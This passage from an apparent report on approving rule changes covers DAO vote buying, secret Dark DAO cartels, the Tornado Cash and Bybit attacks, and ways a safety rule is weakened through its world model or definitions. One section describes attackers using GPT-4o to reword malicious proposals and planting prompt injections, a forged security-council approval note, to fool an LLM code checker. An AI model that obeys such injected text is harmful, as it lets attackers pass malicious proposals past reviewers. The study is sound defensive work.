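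These schemes work only if the approvers believe the briber will pay. If exactly five of the nine approvers voted in favour, all five votes would be decisive and the briber would owe about $5 million. A smart contract holding the money could remove any doubt about payment. The approvers must also be unable to agree among themselves to refuse. One dollar is enough only if they care about nothing except the result. An approver who might be prosecuted or voted out of office for supporting the change would want compensation for that risk even if their vote was not decisive.

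The price of the bribe depends heavily on the signing threshold. If all nine approvers must sign, every signature is decisive and the briber owes $9,000,009. If eight are enough and all nine sign, no single signature is decisive and the price drops back to nine dollars. One approver who refused every bribe would raise it again to about $8 million, because the other eight signatures would all be decisive. With a threshold of five, it would take four such approvers to make every remaining signature decisive.

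### Bidding against a rival

The nine-dollar bribe also assumes that nobody makes a counteroffer. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder, in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), modelled a contest in which a second buyer can respond to the first one's payments. Suppose the nine approvers have no preference of their own, five must sign, and a defender would spend up to $12 million to stop the change. The briber has to pay each approver so much that the defender cannot afford to win back enough of them:

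| Approvers the briber pays | Approvers the defender must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $12 million | $60 million |
| 7 | 3 | $4 million | $28 million |
| 9 | 5 | $2.4 million | $21.6 million |

Paying all nine approvers is cheapest, because a bare majority would be lost if the defender won back one of them. The total is *n* × W / (*n* − *k* + 1), where *n* is the number of approvers, *k* is the number of signatures required, W is the defender's budget, and *n* − *k* + 1 is the smallest number of approvers who can block an amendment. Raising the threshold from five signatures to eight increases the price from $21.6 million to $54 million.

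Money helps a defender only if there is time to spend it. At Compound, the contract had recorded how many votes each holder had before voting began, so buying tokens at the end would not have helped. Opponents could only have persuaded holders who had not yet voted, and they had eight minutes to do so after the group cast its last vote.

### Open markets

Some DAOs have public markets in votes. Curve's token holders regularly decide which trading pools receive newly issued tokens, and other projects pay them to favour particular pools. Convex, a project that collects these votes, holds many of them, and a marketplace called Votium pays Convex's token holders to direct them. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, describe a similar marketplace, Hidden Hand, which had handled more than $35 million in bribes. Holders can delegate their votes to Hidden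 Hand, which casts them wherever they earn the most.

These votes distribute a subsidy and do not change the rules, but Colebrander and Nave think Hidden Hand could extend its system to ordinary proposals with little work. LobbyFi already sells votes on ordinary proposals. Token holders delegate to it and can withdraw at any time. For each proposal, LobbyFi sells the whole block of votes at a fixed price or by auction. If no bid reaches the minimum, it abstains, which still counts towards the quorum.

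In April 2025 a user named hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an Arbitrum committee election. Arbitrum's *DAO Discussion* values the underlying tokens at $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15 percent as much as the tokens. The votes all went to one candidate, Joseph Schiarizzi. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) reports that they helped him win a seat that paid 66 ether, 13 times the price of the votes. An earlier buyer had paid 0.0652 ether, roughly $130, for 20.1 million votes on a different proposal.

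A group called blockful also bought LobbyFi votes in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council. In *Governance Security*, blockful described the purchase as a stress test meant to improve the DAO's defences. A commenter put the price at 1.4 ether. A buyer with worse intentions could seek influence over the council's emergency powers in the same way.

Buying a major Arbitrum proposal would be harder. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be reasonably sure of success. LobbyFi and a similar service controlled about 26 million, and lending markets could supply another 50 million. LobbyFi says it refuses to sell votes on harmful proposals and votes against them instead. This helps, but its own team decides what is harmful, and a rival service could be less scrupulous. On Arbitrum's forum, some delegates opposed banning LobbyFi and preferred to get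 more token holders to vote, which would reduce the influence of any block of purchased votes.

Paid votes can also serve a defensible purpose. In April 2022 a thief took $80 million from lending pools run by Rari, part of an organization called Tribe DAO. Tribe's members voted to compensate the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision after the core team raised legal concerns. Two of the victims, Olympus and Frax, had lost about $21 million between them. They publicly offered voters about ten cents per token, more than $9 million in total, to support full repayment, and members approved it in September. Olympus and Frax used the bribe to enforce a promise members had already made, although they also stood to recover more than they spent.

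### Secret markets

Open markets at least let members see that someone is buying votes. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Philip Daian and co-authors, Hacking Distributed, 2018) explains that vote buying in political elections is usually limited because it is a crime, a secret ballot lets voters take the money and vote freely, and sellers cannot be sure of being paid. On a blockchain, pseudonyms make prosecution harder, and a smart contract can check the vote and guarantee the payment.

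An ordinary contract would reveal how many votes it had bought. Daian and co-authors therefore proposed a "Dark DAO", a cartel that buys votes secretly using trusted hardware, a processor that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner and can prove to others which program it is running. A voter installs a wallet that runs the briber's program. The hardware proves that the wallet can cast the vote the briber wants but cannot steal the voter's money. The cartel could collect votes until it reached a hidden threshold, so nobody outside would notice a failed attempt. Even its founder might not know how many people had joined.

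Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built working prototypes. Their main one targets votes on Snapshot and uses Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs inside trusted hardware:

1. A contract on Sapphire creates the voter's secret key inside the hardware, so the voter can use the key but never sees it.
2. The voter gives the Dark DAO the right to sign on one particular proposal, and from then on the contract refuses to sign the voter's own ballot for it.
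3. The Dark DAO signs the ballot that the briber has paid for, and the voter collects the bribe.
4. The voter can use the key for everything else throughout.

A voter's transactions cost about a third of a cent in total, and setting up the scheme cost about two cents. The secrecy was imperfect, because Sapphire still shows who sends and receives each transaction. A second prototype was easier to use but hid less.

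Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a briber could usually approach a few large holders instead. Spreading tokens widely protects a DAO against collusion by a few insiders, but they argue that it also increases the danger from Dark DAOs. A briber then has to organize many people, which a Dark DAO makes easy, and small holders sell their votes cheaply because each has so little influence on the result.

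Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a Dark DAO at Arbitrum, but this is weak evidence that none existed, since a successful one would leave few signs. Even a false rumour of one could make members doubt a fair result.

### Remedies and how to get round them

A snapshot, which counts votes from holdings at an earlier moment, defeats flash loans. It did not protect Compound, because the group had spent four months collecting tokens. It can also help an attacker, who can sell after the snapshot and still vote, no longer holding tokens that could lose value. If members know the snapshot date in advance, an attacker can borrow tokens for that day. But if the snapshot comes before the proposal, only the proposer knows when to buy, and opponents cannot acquire votes to resist.

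**Time-weighted votes.** *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording balances at many moments and giving each voter a weighted sum of them. With equal weights over 120 days, someone who bought steadily over that period would have about half the votes of someone who held the same number of tokens from the start. If the group at Compound had bought steadily, it would have had around 341,000 votes and lost, provided its opponents were long-term holders. But it could have gained full voting weight by holding its tokens for another four months. The method also favours old holders over newcomers, and it offers little protection in a new DAO, where nobody has held tokens for long.

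Curve uses a stricter version, in which holders lock their tokens for up to four years and get more votes for longer locks. This keeps voters exposed to the consequences of their decisions, and Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's governance. But holders still sell their votes in a market while their tokens are locked, so neither locking nor time-weighting stops a briber from paying long-term holders.

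Angle, Origin and Frax extend a vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. This would have helped at Compound, where the proposal was far short of the required 400,000 votes in favour until the final 34 minutes. An attacker who knew the rule could reach the quorum early and hold back only the votes needed to win. Extending the vote whenever the lead changes would deal with this, but the extensions would need a limit so that neither side could prolong the vote indefinitely. On the last day of a vote, Lido accepts only votes against the proposal. A proposal can then still be defeated by surprise, but this is usually less harmful than a surprise victory because supporters can try again. None of these rules helps against a buyer whose majority is large enough to survive the extra time.

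**Secret ballots.** Illuvium, a gaming project, encrypts votes until voting ends and then reveals them. This prevents a running tally from making members complacent, but a briber can still check afterwards who voted as agreed. Permanent secrecy would make ordinary bribery harder. It would not stop a Dark DAO, because the briber's program casts the votes itself, so the briber needs no proof of them. Cryptographers have designed ballots that resist this kind of control, but the designs generally require a trusted process to create voters' keys, and people on an open blockchain create their own.

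**Votes tied to identity.** Giving each verified person one vote would make tokens useless to a vote buyer, but people could still rent out their credentials through a Dark DAO. Quadratic voting, which gives a holder of *t* tokens √*t* votes, is meant to limit the influence of the rich, but Austgen and colleagues show how it can increase that influence. A holder of 256 tokens normally gets 16 votes. If the holder keeps four tokens and lends four to each of 63 bribed members, the 64 accounts have two votes each, or 128 in total. The hardware forces the members to vote as directed and return the tokens.

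### When the approvers are states or firms

The approvers of an AI agreement would be few and publicly known, and nobody could buy or borrow their seats on an exchange. Someone could still gain a vote by buying the firm that held it, as Justin Sun bought Steemit, unless the agreement suspended the vote of any approver that came under new control. Companies also have defences against takeovers, such as poison pills, which dilute a hostile buyer's stake.

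Two of the usual obstacles to bribery, legal bans and the secret ballot, would be weaker than in a national election. A government can openly, and often lawfully, offer another government aid, trade concessions or access to chips in return for its signature. Signatures on a rule change would also be visible, so the buyer could check that the signer had kept its word. Keeping signatures secret would make checking harder, but it would also prevent citizens and the other parties from holding an approver responsible for a dangerous vote.

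That accountability is the main protection against the nine-dollar bribe. A government that expected political damage from weakening a safety rule would demand compensation for its signature even if others had already decided the matter. Requiring unanimity would also help, because every signature would be decisive. The scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips requires all approvers to agree to new rules, but only a majority to extend old ones. A briber who benefited from an outdated, permissive ruleset might therefore find it much cheaper to buy an extension than a change.

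An approver that created its signing key alone could secretly place the key in hardware that signed whatever a buyer wanted. States, as a small group of known approvers, could prevent this by requiring everyone to create their keys in devices that all of them had inspected. This remedy is unavailable to anonymous token holders, and it would not stop an official who had agreed to sign for money from using an inspected device to do so.

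## Proposals whose code does something other than their description

An honest approver can vote for a harmful change without knowing it. People deciding on an amendment usually read a description in ordinary language, but the machine executes code. Unless the procedure ensures the description matches the code, whoever writes both can describe one change and implement another.

*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from DAOs on Ethereum. At Pepe Cash, a token project, a proposal was described as moving about 4 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet. It closely copied one that members had already approved, but its code sent 12.6 trillion tokens to the proposer. At Fei, a proposal was described as a routine exchange of tokens for 94,000 DAI, a dollar-backed currency, but its code would have given an attacker administrator rights over a proxy. At Aggregated Finance,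 a proposal whose entire description was the letter "a" passed, and its code transferred 90 ether.

Reading the code would expose such tricks, but few voters can read it, and those who can often don't. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Defining DLT Immutability*, interviewed seven people who run computers for Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains, and asked how often they check an upgrade's code before installing it. One reviewed about 90 percent of upgrades, one reviewed none, and one reviewed emergency upgrades but never the larger ones. Those who skipped reviews lacked time, did not understand the code well enough, or received it only hours before the upgrade. One assumed that other operators reviewed the code on blockchains with a lot of money at stake, but had never confirmed it. The seven volunteers are not a representative sample, but they do this work professionally, and ordinary token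 holders are unlikely to be more careful.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits so that nobody can trace a withdrawal to its source. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on changes. A proposer first puts the code for a change on the blockchain as a separate contract. If the holders approve the change, the governance contract uses *delegatecall* to run the code at that contract's address with the governance contract's own powers.

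In May 2023 someone proposed to penalize certain relayers, the service's intermediaries, for cheating. The proposer claimed that the proposal used the same logic as an earlier one that had passed. According to 0xvj, a blogger who reconstructed the attack, the proposer had added a function named *emergencyStop*, which destroyed the proposal contract. Members approved the proposal on 20 May.

A proposal that can delete itself sounds harmless. At that time, however, Ethereum let people put new code at the address of a destroyed contract if they could make the address come out the same. Ethereum normally computes a contract's address from its creator's address and a counter of how many contracts that creator has made. The contract's own code plays no part. A second method, CREATE2, ignores the counter and uses the creator's address, a number the creator picks, and the code that sets up the new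 contract. The attacker combined the two:

1. Before the vote, the attacker used CREATE2 to make a contract known as the deployer.
2. The deployer made the harmless proposal contract by the normal method.
3. After the vote, the attacker destroyed both contracts, which reset the deployer's counter.
4. The attacker made the deployer again with CREATE2. The inputs were the same, so it got its old address back.
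5. The deployer made a new contract with malicious code. Its own address and its counter were the same as before, so the malicious contract landed at the address that members had approved.

The attacker then executed the proposal. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports that the new code credited 10,000 TORN to each of a group of addresses that had appeared a week earlier. People had noticed those addresses locking zero tokens in the voting system and dismissed the activity as a failed attack. The addresses now held 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 genuine ones.

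With that majority, the attacker took 483,000 TORN from the voting vault and sold most of it for $680,000 worth of ether, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023). The attacker could not take the roughly $275 million in the mixing pools because nobody could change those contracts. The exception was a small pool on another blockchain, holding about 500 ether, which governance could change after a seven-day timelock.

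Soon afterwards the attacker proposed to cancel the false votes. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported more than 517,000 votes in favour while voting was still open. The vote was largely a formality, since the attacker could have decided it either way. TORN had lost over 36 percent of its value after the attack and recovered 8 percent on news of the proposal, so the attacker may have made the proposal partly to raise the price of the remaining tokens. In July, OpenZeppelin (2023) wrote that the attacker had decided to give control back.

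Ethereum disabled this technique in March 2024. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6780* specifies that a contract can delete itself only within the transaction that creates it. A later self-destruct call only sends the contract's ether elsewhere, so a contract that has existed throughout a vote can no longer be deleted. The change's developers wanted it partly because of a planned reorganization of how Ethereum stores data. EVM Threat Models' *Opcode Summary* warns that some networks built on Ethereum have not adopted the change on the same schedule, so the technique may still work there.

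Approving an address can still differ from approving the code it contains. If a proposal calls an upgradeable contract, whoever can replace that contract's logic can change what the proposal does between the vote and the execution, without destroying anything. Members also sometimes approve calls to contracts whose source code they cannot read. Ma and colleagues found that nobody had published the source code for 1,172 of the about 120,000 contract addresses that proposals called.

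### Bybit

Signatories who check each transaction individually can be deceived in the same way. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its ether in an upgradeable multisignature contract that needed three signatures. Staff managed the contract through a website run by its developer, Safe. On 21 February 2025 they approved what they thought was a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, and the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion.

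The thieves belonged to the Lazarus Group, which also robbed Ronin. They did not need to steal Bybit's keys. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they deceived one of Safe's developers, took over his computer, and used it to get temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account. They then altered the program that the website ran in visitors' browsers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the program worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. For them, it did the following:

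1. It saved a copy of the transaction the signer wanted to approve.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device for signature.
3. It attached the resulting signature to the saved copy, so the next signer saw nothing unusual on the website.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that every signer's screen had shown the correct address.

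In the Bybit theft, three honest signers approved a transaction they believed was a payment. It called a function named *transfer* in a contract written by the thieves, but the function transferred nothing. Because the wallet ran it with *delegatecall*, the function could overwrite the wallet's own data, and it replaced the address of the wallet's logic contract. The signers had therefore approved an amendment to all the wallet's rules, and the new rules let the thieves empty the wallet. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the attack.

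Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their hardware device. Checking them would have been difficult, though, because even a device that could display the transaction's fields would have shown the contract being called and the instructions to it as long strings of digits and letters. The clearest warning was a field containing a 1, for *delegatecall*, where an ordinary transfer of ether has a 0. But Bybit had deliberately signed a similar *delegatecall* transaction in January, so Rivas and colleagues think even this could have looked normal.

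A higher signing threshold would have given little protection, because the signers all relied on the same website.

### Three gaps and their remedies

Pepe Cash, Tornado Cash and Compound's faulty Proposal 62 failed at different points between the description and the result:

| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Between the description and the code | Pepe Cash, Bybit | Independent display and simulation |
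| Between the code reviewed and the code executed | Tornado Cash | Signatures on a hash of the contents |
| Between the code and its effect in the live system | Compound's Proposal 62 | A machine-checked statement of what the change may alter |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If Tornado Cash's members had voted on a hash of the proposal's code, and the governance contract had recomputed it before execution, the replacement contract would have failed the check. The hash must also cover any replaceable code that the proposal calls. A hash check would not have helped Bybit, because the signatures matched the malicious transaction exactly.

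Bybit needed to check the transaction with software that did not come from Safe. Simulating the transaction on a copy of the blockchain would have shown the wallet's logic address changing. The simulation has to be independent too. Cai and colleagues point out that Tally can display a simulated result, but the proposer supplies it. At Tornado Cash, even an independent simulation during the vote would have run the harmless version of the code.

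Rivas and colleagues suggest a different way to make transactions readable, using a simpler wallet that can make payments but cannot run arbitrary code. A hardware device could then display every possible transaction in plain terms. But the owners could no longer use the wallet for anything its designers had not foreseen.

Code that matches its description and hash can still do harm, because its effect depends on the system around it. For example, a proposal might calculate a payment from the market price on the day of execution, so a simulation run a week earlier would show a different amount.

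To limit such surprises, each proposal could include a short statement of what it may alter, such as the interest rate in two named markets and nothing else. The governance contract would run the change, compare the system before and after, and undo the change if it had altered anything outside the statement. The statement could fit on a hardware device's screen. For a payment from Bybit's wallet, the statement would have allowed the balance to fall by a stated amount and required the logic address to stay the same.

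The wallet itself would have to enforce the statement. Rivas and colleagues propose an internal service that checks transactions against the exchange's policies. But Safe's contract lets anyone submit a signed transaction, and in the Bybit theft the thieves submitted it themselves. A service outside the wallet could therefore protect the wallet only by acting before the last signature.

Comparing the system before and after Compound's Proposal 62 executed would probably not have caught the bug, because the losses came later, when users claimed their rewards. Compound would have needed to check at every claim that the user was not taking more than they had earned.

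### Can software compare the text with the code?

Two teams have built tools that look for mismatches automatically. Ma and colleagues' tool uses language-processing software to pick out the sentences that describe code, then checks whether those sentences mention every function the code calls and every parameter, such as an amount or a recipient. Cai and colleagues' tool first simulates the proposal by copying the state of Ethereum just after submission, casting votes from addresses that have voted before, moving the clock forward and executing the proposal. A large language model then compares the resulting list of actions with the description. The simulation worked for 89.3 percent of 10,190 past proposals.

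The way they question the model matters a great deal. When they simply asked GPT-4o whether the code did anything hidden or malicious, it missed more than half of the mismatches. It did much better when it had to quote the passage in the description that justified each action. The full system also requires the passage to give an address, an amount or a named operation if the action is risky, such as a payment or a change of administrator. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of mismatches that the tool found:

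| Method | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing, functions | 1,500 functions | 81% | 87% |
| Language processing, parameters | 3,122 parameters | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, direct question | 144 proposals | 61.2% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o, quoted evidence | 144 proposals | 83.9% | 83.0% |
| Full system with simulation | 3,864 proposals | 81.7% | 98.3% |

The last row means that the system missed about 15 of 893 mismatches and raised about 200 false alarms. Cai and colleagues intend it to select proposals for human review, where a false alarm does little harm. However, their appendix divides the 893 mismatches into 69 malicious proposals and 475 careless ones, which add up to only 544. This casts some doubt on the labels used to calculate the error rates.

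Careless descriptions are a bigger practical problem than false alarms. Ma and colleagues judged that about 90 percent of 25,051 proposals lacked a description consistent with their code. Much of this comes from one platform, Aragon, where most proposals did not describe their code at all, but even on the other platforms about 80 percent failed. Their tool flagged all 13 real attacks they tried it on, but a tool that flagged 90 percent of proposals at random would have a one-in-four chance of doing the same. Members who see a warning on nearly every proposal will soon ignore the warnings. For the tool to be useful, a DAO would first have to reject proposals that lack complete descriptions.

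An attacker can also write the description to fool the checker. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o reword 84 malicious proposals. About 20 percent of attempts succeeded when GPT-4o was given the published method, and about 30 percent when it was given the checker's exact instructions. An attacker with a copy of the checker could test wordings in private and submit only one that passes. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance, at least one of five would succeed 83 percent of the time.

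A cruder trick is to put instructions to the model in the description, for instance a forged note that a security council has already approved everything. The most effective of these instructions changed the model's verdict in up to 60 percent of cases. Marking off the description and telling the model to treat it only as data reduced this to 4 percent.

Because the simulation starts from the moment of submission, it would not reveal code swapped in later, as happened at Tornado Cash. A DAO could repeat the simulation just before execution, or check that the code's hash has not changed.

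### What to show the approvers of an AI specification

The approvers of an AI agreement might be ministers, regulators or company directors, few of whom could read a formal specification. If they relied on the proposer's summary, they would be in the same position as Pepe Cash's members.

Approvers could instead look at changed verdicts, which are cases that the current rules forbid and the proposed rules would allow, or the reverse. Suppose the parties to the DNA machine consider raising the risk limit from one in a million to one in 100,000. They run both versions on 20,000 past orders, and the verdicts differ on 40, all of which the machine refused and would accept under the new limit. One is a sequence with an estimated risk of one in 400,000. An approver doesn't need to read any formulas to ask a biologist what that sequence could be used for. In the earlier notation, these 40 orders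 belong to B(R′) but not to B(R), which proves that the change is a weakening.

An empty list would prove much less. If one possible order in 10,000 were dangerous and newly permitted, a random sample of 1,000 orders would miss all of them 90 percent of the time. Past orders are also mostly honest, and someone planning to misuse the machine would submit something else. Software should therefore search for behaviour that the old rules forbid and the new ones permit. For simple rules it might prove that there is none, but with a detailed world model such a proof may be infeasible.

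The proposer should not choose the cases, because it could leave out those with alarming results. Each party could prepare its own cases in secret and reveal them once the text of the amendment is final. Each should also run the comparison on its own computers, because otherwise one compromised program could show them all false information, as Safe's website did to the signers at Bybit.

The parties could also require a machine-checked statement of the amendment's scope. The proposer would name a class of behaviour C, such as making sequences for one family of vaccines, and the verifier would have to prove that everything newly permitted falls within C, that is, B(R′) \ B(R) ⊆ C. Approvers would then need to understand C but not the whole specification. The proof would still depend on the definitions it uses, so an accurate description can mislead if those definitions have changed.

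Signatures would have to cover a hash of the specification, the world model, the set of permissible values and the verifier together. If the signed text referred only to "the current world model", whoever maintained the model could replace it after the vote and so change what the machine may do. Tornado Cash's attacker similarly replaced the code at an approved address. The parties would also need a way to check which version a deployed system is running.

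A large amendment might change thousands of verdicts, more than anyone could examine. Someone would have to group and summarize them, so approvers would again rely on a description. Approvers could refuse any amendment that newly permits more cases than their own experts can review, but proposers might respond by splitting it into smaller ones.

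## Weakening a rule by changing its definitions or world model

Approvers who read every word of a safety rule can still miss a weakening, because what the rule forbids also depends on inputs outside its text. The kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe covers only the situations that the world model includes. If someone removes from the model the situations in which a system does harm, the system can pass the unchanged rule with a valid proof.

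### Why a smaller model is easier to satisfy

Let M be the set of situations that the world model allows, where a situation is one complete way that events could unfold. In its strictest form, a guarantee has this structure:

for every situation w in M, the system keeps the rule in w.

Now suppose someone replaces M with a smaller set M′ contained in M. A system that keeps the rule throughout M also keeps it throughout M′, because the old proof covered every situation in M′. But a system that keeps the rule throughout M′ may break it in a situation that only M contains. Shrinking the model therefore never disqualifies a system and may let new ones through. In the earlier notation, B(R′) contains everything in B(R), and the change is a weakening if B(R′) contains anything more.

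In the extreme case, M′ is empty and every system passes, because no situation remains in which a system could fail. This can happen by accident if two of the model's assumptions contradict each other.

The argument also applies to guarantees that hold with a stated probability. When the model contains several probability distributions, a cautious verifier reports the highest risk under any of them. Deleting a distribution can lower the reported risk but never raise it.

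Most revisions to a world model add some situations and remove others. Neither the old model nor the new one then includes every situation in the other, so someone has to verify the system again to find out whether it is still safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of including too much. For example, they suggest that a model list the things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier require the system to be safe for all of them. This removes the need to predict human behaviour exactly, but whoever edits the list decides how strict the rule is.

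### A machine that must never touch anyone

Factories have long used simple world models of this kind. The international standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a dangerous machine and safeguards such as a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as

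S = K × T + DDS + Z

where S is the distance, K the assumed speed of the approaching person, and T the time the whole system takes to respond. DDS and Z are allowances that together form a margin. K is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a moving hand or arm.

Suppose a press takes 0.5 seconds to stop and needs a margin of 0.2 metres. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the light curtain must be 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0 metres away. If someone changes the assumed speed to 1.0 metres per second, the required distance falls to 0.7 metres. The rule is still "never touch a person", and the proof that the press obeys it is still valid for everyone who walks at 1.0 metres per second or less. But a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would reach the press about 0.06 seconds before it stopped.

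Even a model made in good faith leaves things out. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* describes the speeds in the previous edition as "time tested", but notes that the edition did not account for running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres while the press stopped. Because the standard states this limitation, a factory where people might run can put up a barrier, but it would get no such warning if a manufacturer quietly changed K.

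### Definitions, thresholds and other inputs

Someone could weaken the rules of the proposed DNA machine by changing several other inputs. If the parties defined a pathogen as an organism that makes healthy adults ill, the machine could help produce an organism that kills only infants. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. A drafter could settle all those cases permissively and have a respectable argument for each.

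Replacing a vague term with something measurable is also risky. For example, similarity to known pathogens might be a good measure of danger in ordinary orders but miss a dangerous sequence that someone designed to look unfamiliar. Other specifications might define a term using a neural network trained to recognize a human concept. Retraining the network could then change the definition without changing any text that approvers could compare.

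Changing a threshold's units can weaken a rule even if the number stays the same. If a risk limit of one in a million per year becomes one in a million per sequence, a machine that makes 10,000 sequences a year at the new limit has about a 1 percent chance each year of making a dangerous one. That is about 10,000 times the risk the old limit allowed.

Probability estimates can change even if nobody gathers new evidence or removes a situation from the model. Suppose one theory puts the risk of a sequence at one in 300,000 and another puts it at one in two million. With equal weights, the average is about one in 520,000, so the machine refuses the order. If someone reduces the weight of the pessimistic theory to 10 percent, the average falls to about one in 1.3 million and the machine accepts. A verifier that always used the worst estimate would not have this weakness, but the most pessimistic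 theory would determine every decision.

Narrowing the scope of the guarantee can also weaken a rule. If the guarantee covers the DNA machine but not a separate device that joins short sequences into long ones, a customer can order a pathogen in harmless pieces. The guarantee can also be limited in time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that proofs would be easier if they covered a limited period, after which the system must pass again or shut down. But a 30-day proof does not cover an outbreak that begins on day 40, and shutting down the machine would not end the outbreak.

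Lastly, someone could replace the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to check, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Running 1,000 random tests without a failure would justify 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about one in 330. A verifier that instead reported the observed failure rate of zero would let the system pass a limit of one in a million. Formal proofs are easier to protect because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, however complicated the software that found it, and each party could inspect those lines.

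### "Severe pain" in American law

US government lawyers narrowed the definition of torture in this way in 2002. A federal statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. On 1 August, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows, sent the White House a memorandum about interrogations abroad. John Yoo drafted most of it for the head of the office, Jay Bybee. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), the lawyers concluded that physical pain was severe only if its intensity was akin to that of "serious physical injury such as death or organ failure", and mental pain only if it caused lasting psychological harm. Under that reading, interrogators could inflict a great deal of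 pain without committing torture, although the wording of the statute had not changed.

The memorandum also narrowed the statute's scope. The lawyers argued that even if an interrogator's conduct met the narrow definition of torture, applying the statute to interrogations under the president's wartime powers might be unconstitutional, and necessity or self-defence could excuse a violation.

The public learned of the memorandum only when it leaked in June 2004. Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, called it "blatantly wrong", while the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended it as a dispassionate analysis that properly left morality and policy aside. The Office of Legal Counsel replaced it on 30 December 2004. The office's *2004 Memoranda and Opinions* (2004) summarizes the new opinion, which rejected the comparison with organ failure and recognized severe physical suffering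 as distinct from severe physical pain.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004) restored the broader definition, but the office's lawyers wrote that they did not believe the conclusions of their earlier opinions would be different under the new standard. In May 2005 the office again found that the CIA's interrogation techniques did not violate the statute, either singly or in combination. In January 2009 President Obama barred officials from relying on any interpretation of interrogation law that the Justice Department had issued since 11 September 2001.

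If the parties to an AI agreement repaired a definition that was too narrow, they would likewise have to re-verify every system that had passed under it, preferably with different reviewers.

### Compound's new price feed

Compound lends against collateral, so its rules about who may borrow or withdraw depend on market prices. In August 2022, a failed oracle upgrade, Proposal 117, replaced the contract that supplied those prices and left the lending rules unchanged. BeInCrypto reports that the firm GFX Labs proposed it on behalf of Chainlink, a supplier of price data, and that it passed with no votes against.

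When the change took effect on 30 August, it froze Compound's ether market, which Gilbert's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* valued at $800 million. Rekt's *Compound Errors* quotes OpenZeppelin's explanation that the new contract assumed every market had a function called *underlying*, which identifies the token the market handles. The ether market had no such function, so requests for its price failed. Users could repay loans and add collateral but could not withdraw collateral or borrow, according to The Block's *Protocol upgrade accidentally freezes ETH on Compound for 7 days*.

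OpenZeppelin, Dedaub and ABDK had all audited the price feed, according to ForkLog's *Compound temporarily freezes cETH operations due to protocol update error* (2022). Dedaub's *Chainlink Uniswap Anchored View Audit* (2021) was limited in scope. Two auditors spent a week on the price contract and closely related code, and the contracts they named did not include the ether market. The developers also changed the code 26 days after the latest audit report, according to Rekt, so the auditors may not have seen the final version.

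Compound's new input stopped users from doing things that the rules allowed. A faulty input at Moonwell, another lending service, let traders seize collateral that the rules were meant to protect. In February 2026, Moonwell's members approved a new price feed that left out a multiplication. According to ForkLog, the feed priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Moonwell lets anyone repay part of an under-secured loan and take the borrower's collateral in return. This rule had not changed, but the wrong price made it apply to borrowers with ample collateral. Traders seized 1,096 of the tokens, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt.

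Both cases seem to have been mistakes. An attacker could have made the same changes deliberately, and the voters would have found no altered rule to object to.

### Why nobody can freeze the model

Freezing the definitions and the model along with the rule would prevent such changes, but a frozen model can also weaken the rule. If the press's brakes wear until it takes 0.7 seconds to stop, the light curtain should be 1.32 metres away, but 1.0 metres would still pass under the outdated model. Standards bodies revise their models for similar reasons. ISO (2024) lists an edition of ISO 13855 from November 2024, and BSI's *Safety of machinery* notes that the new edition adds a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction.

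A system can also make its own model outdated. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles before that change would be weak evidence of safety after it.

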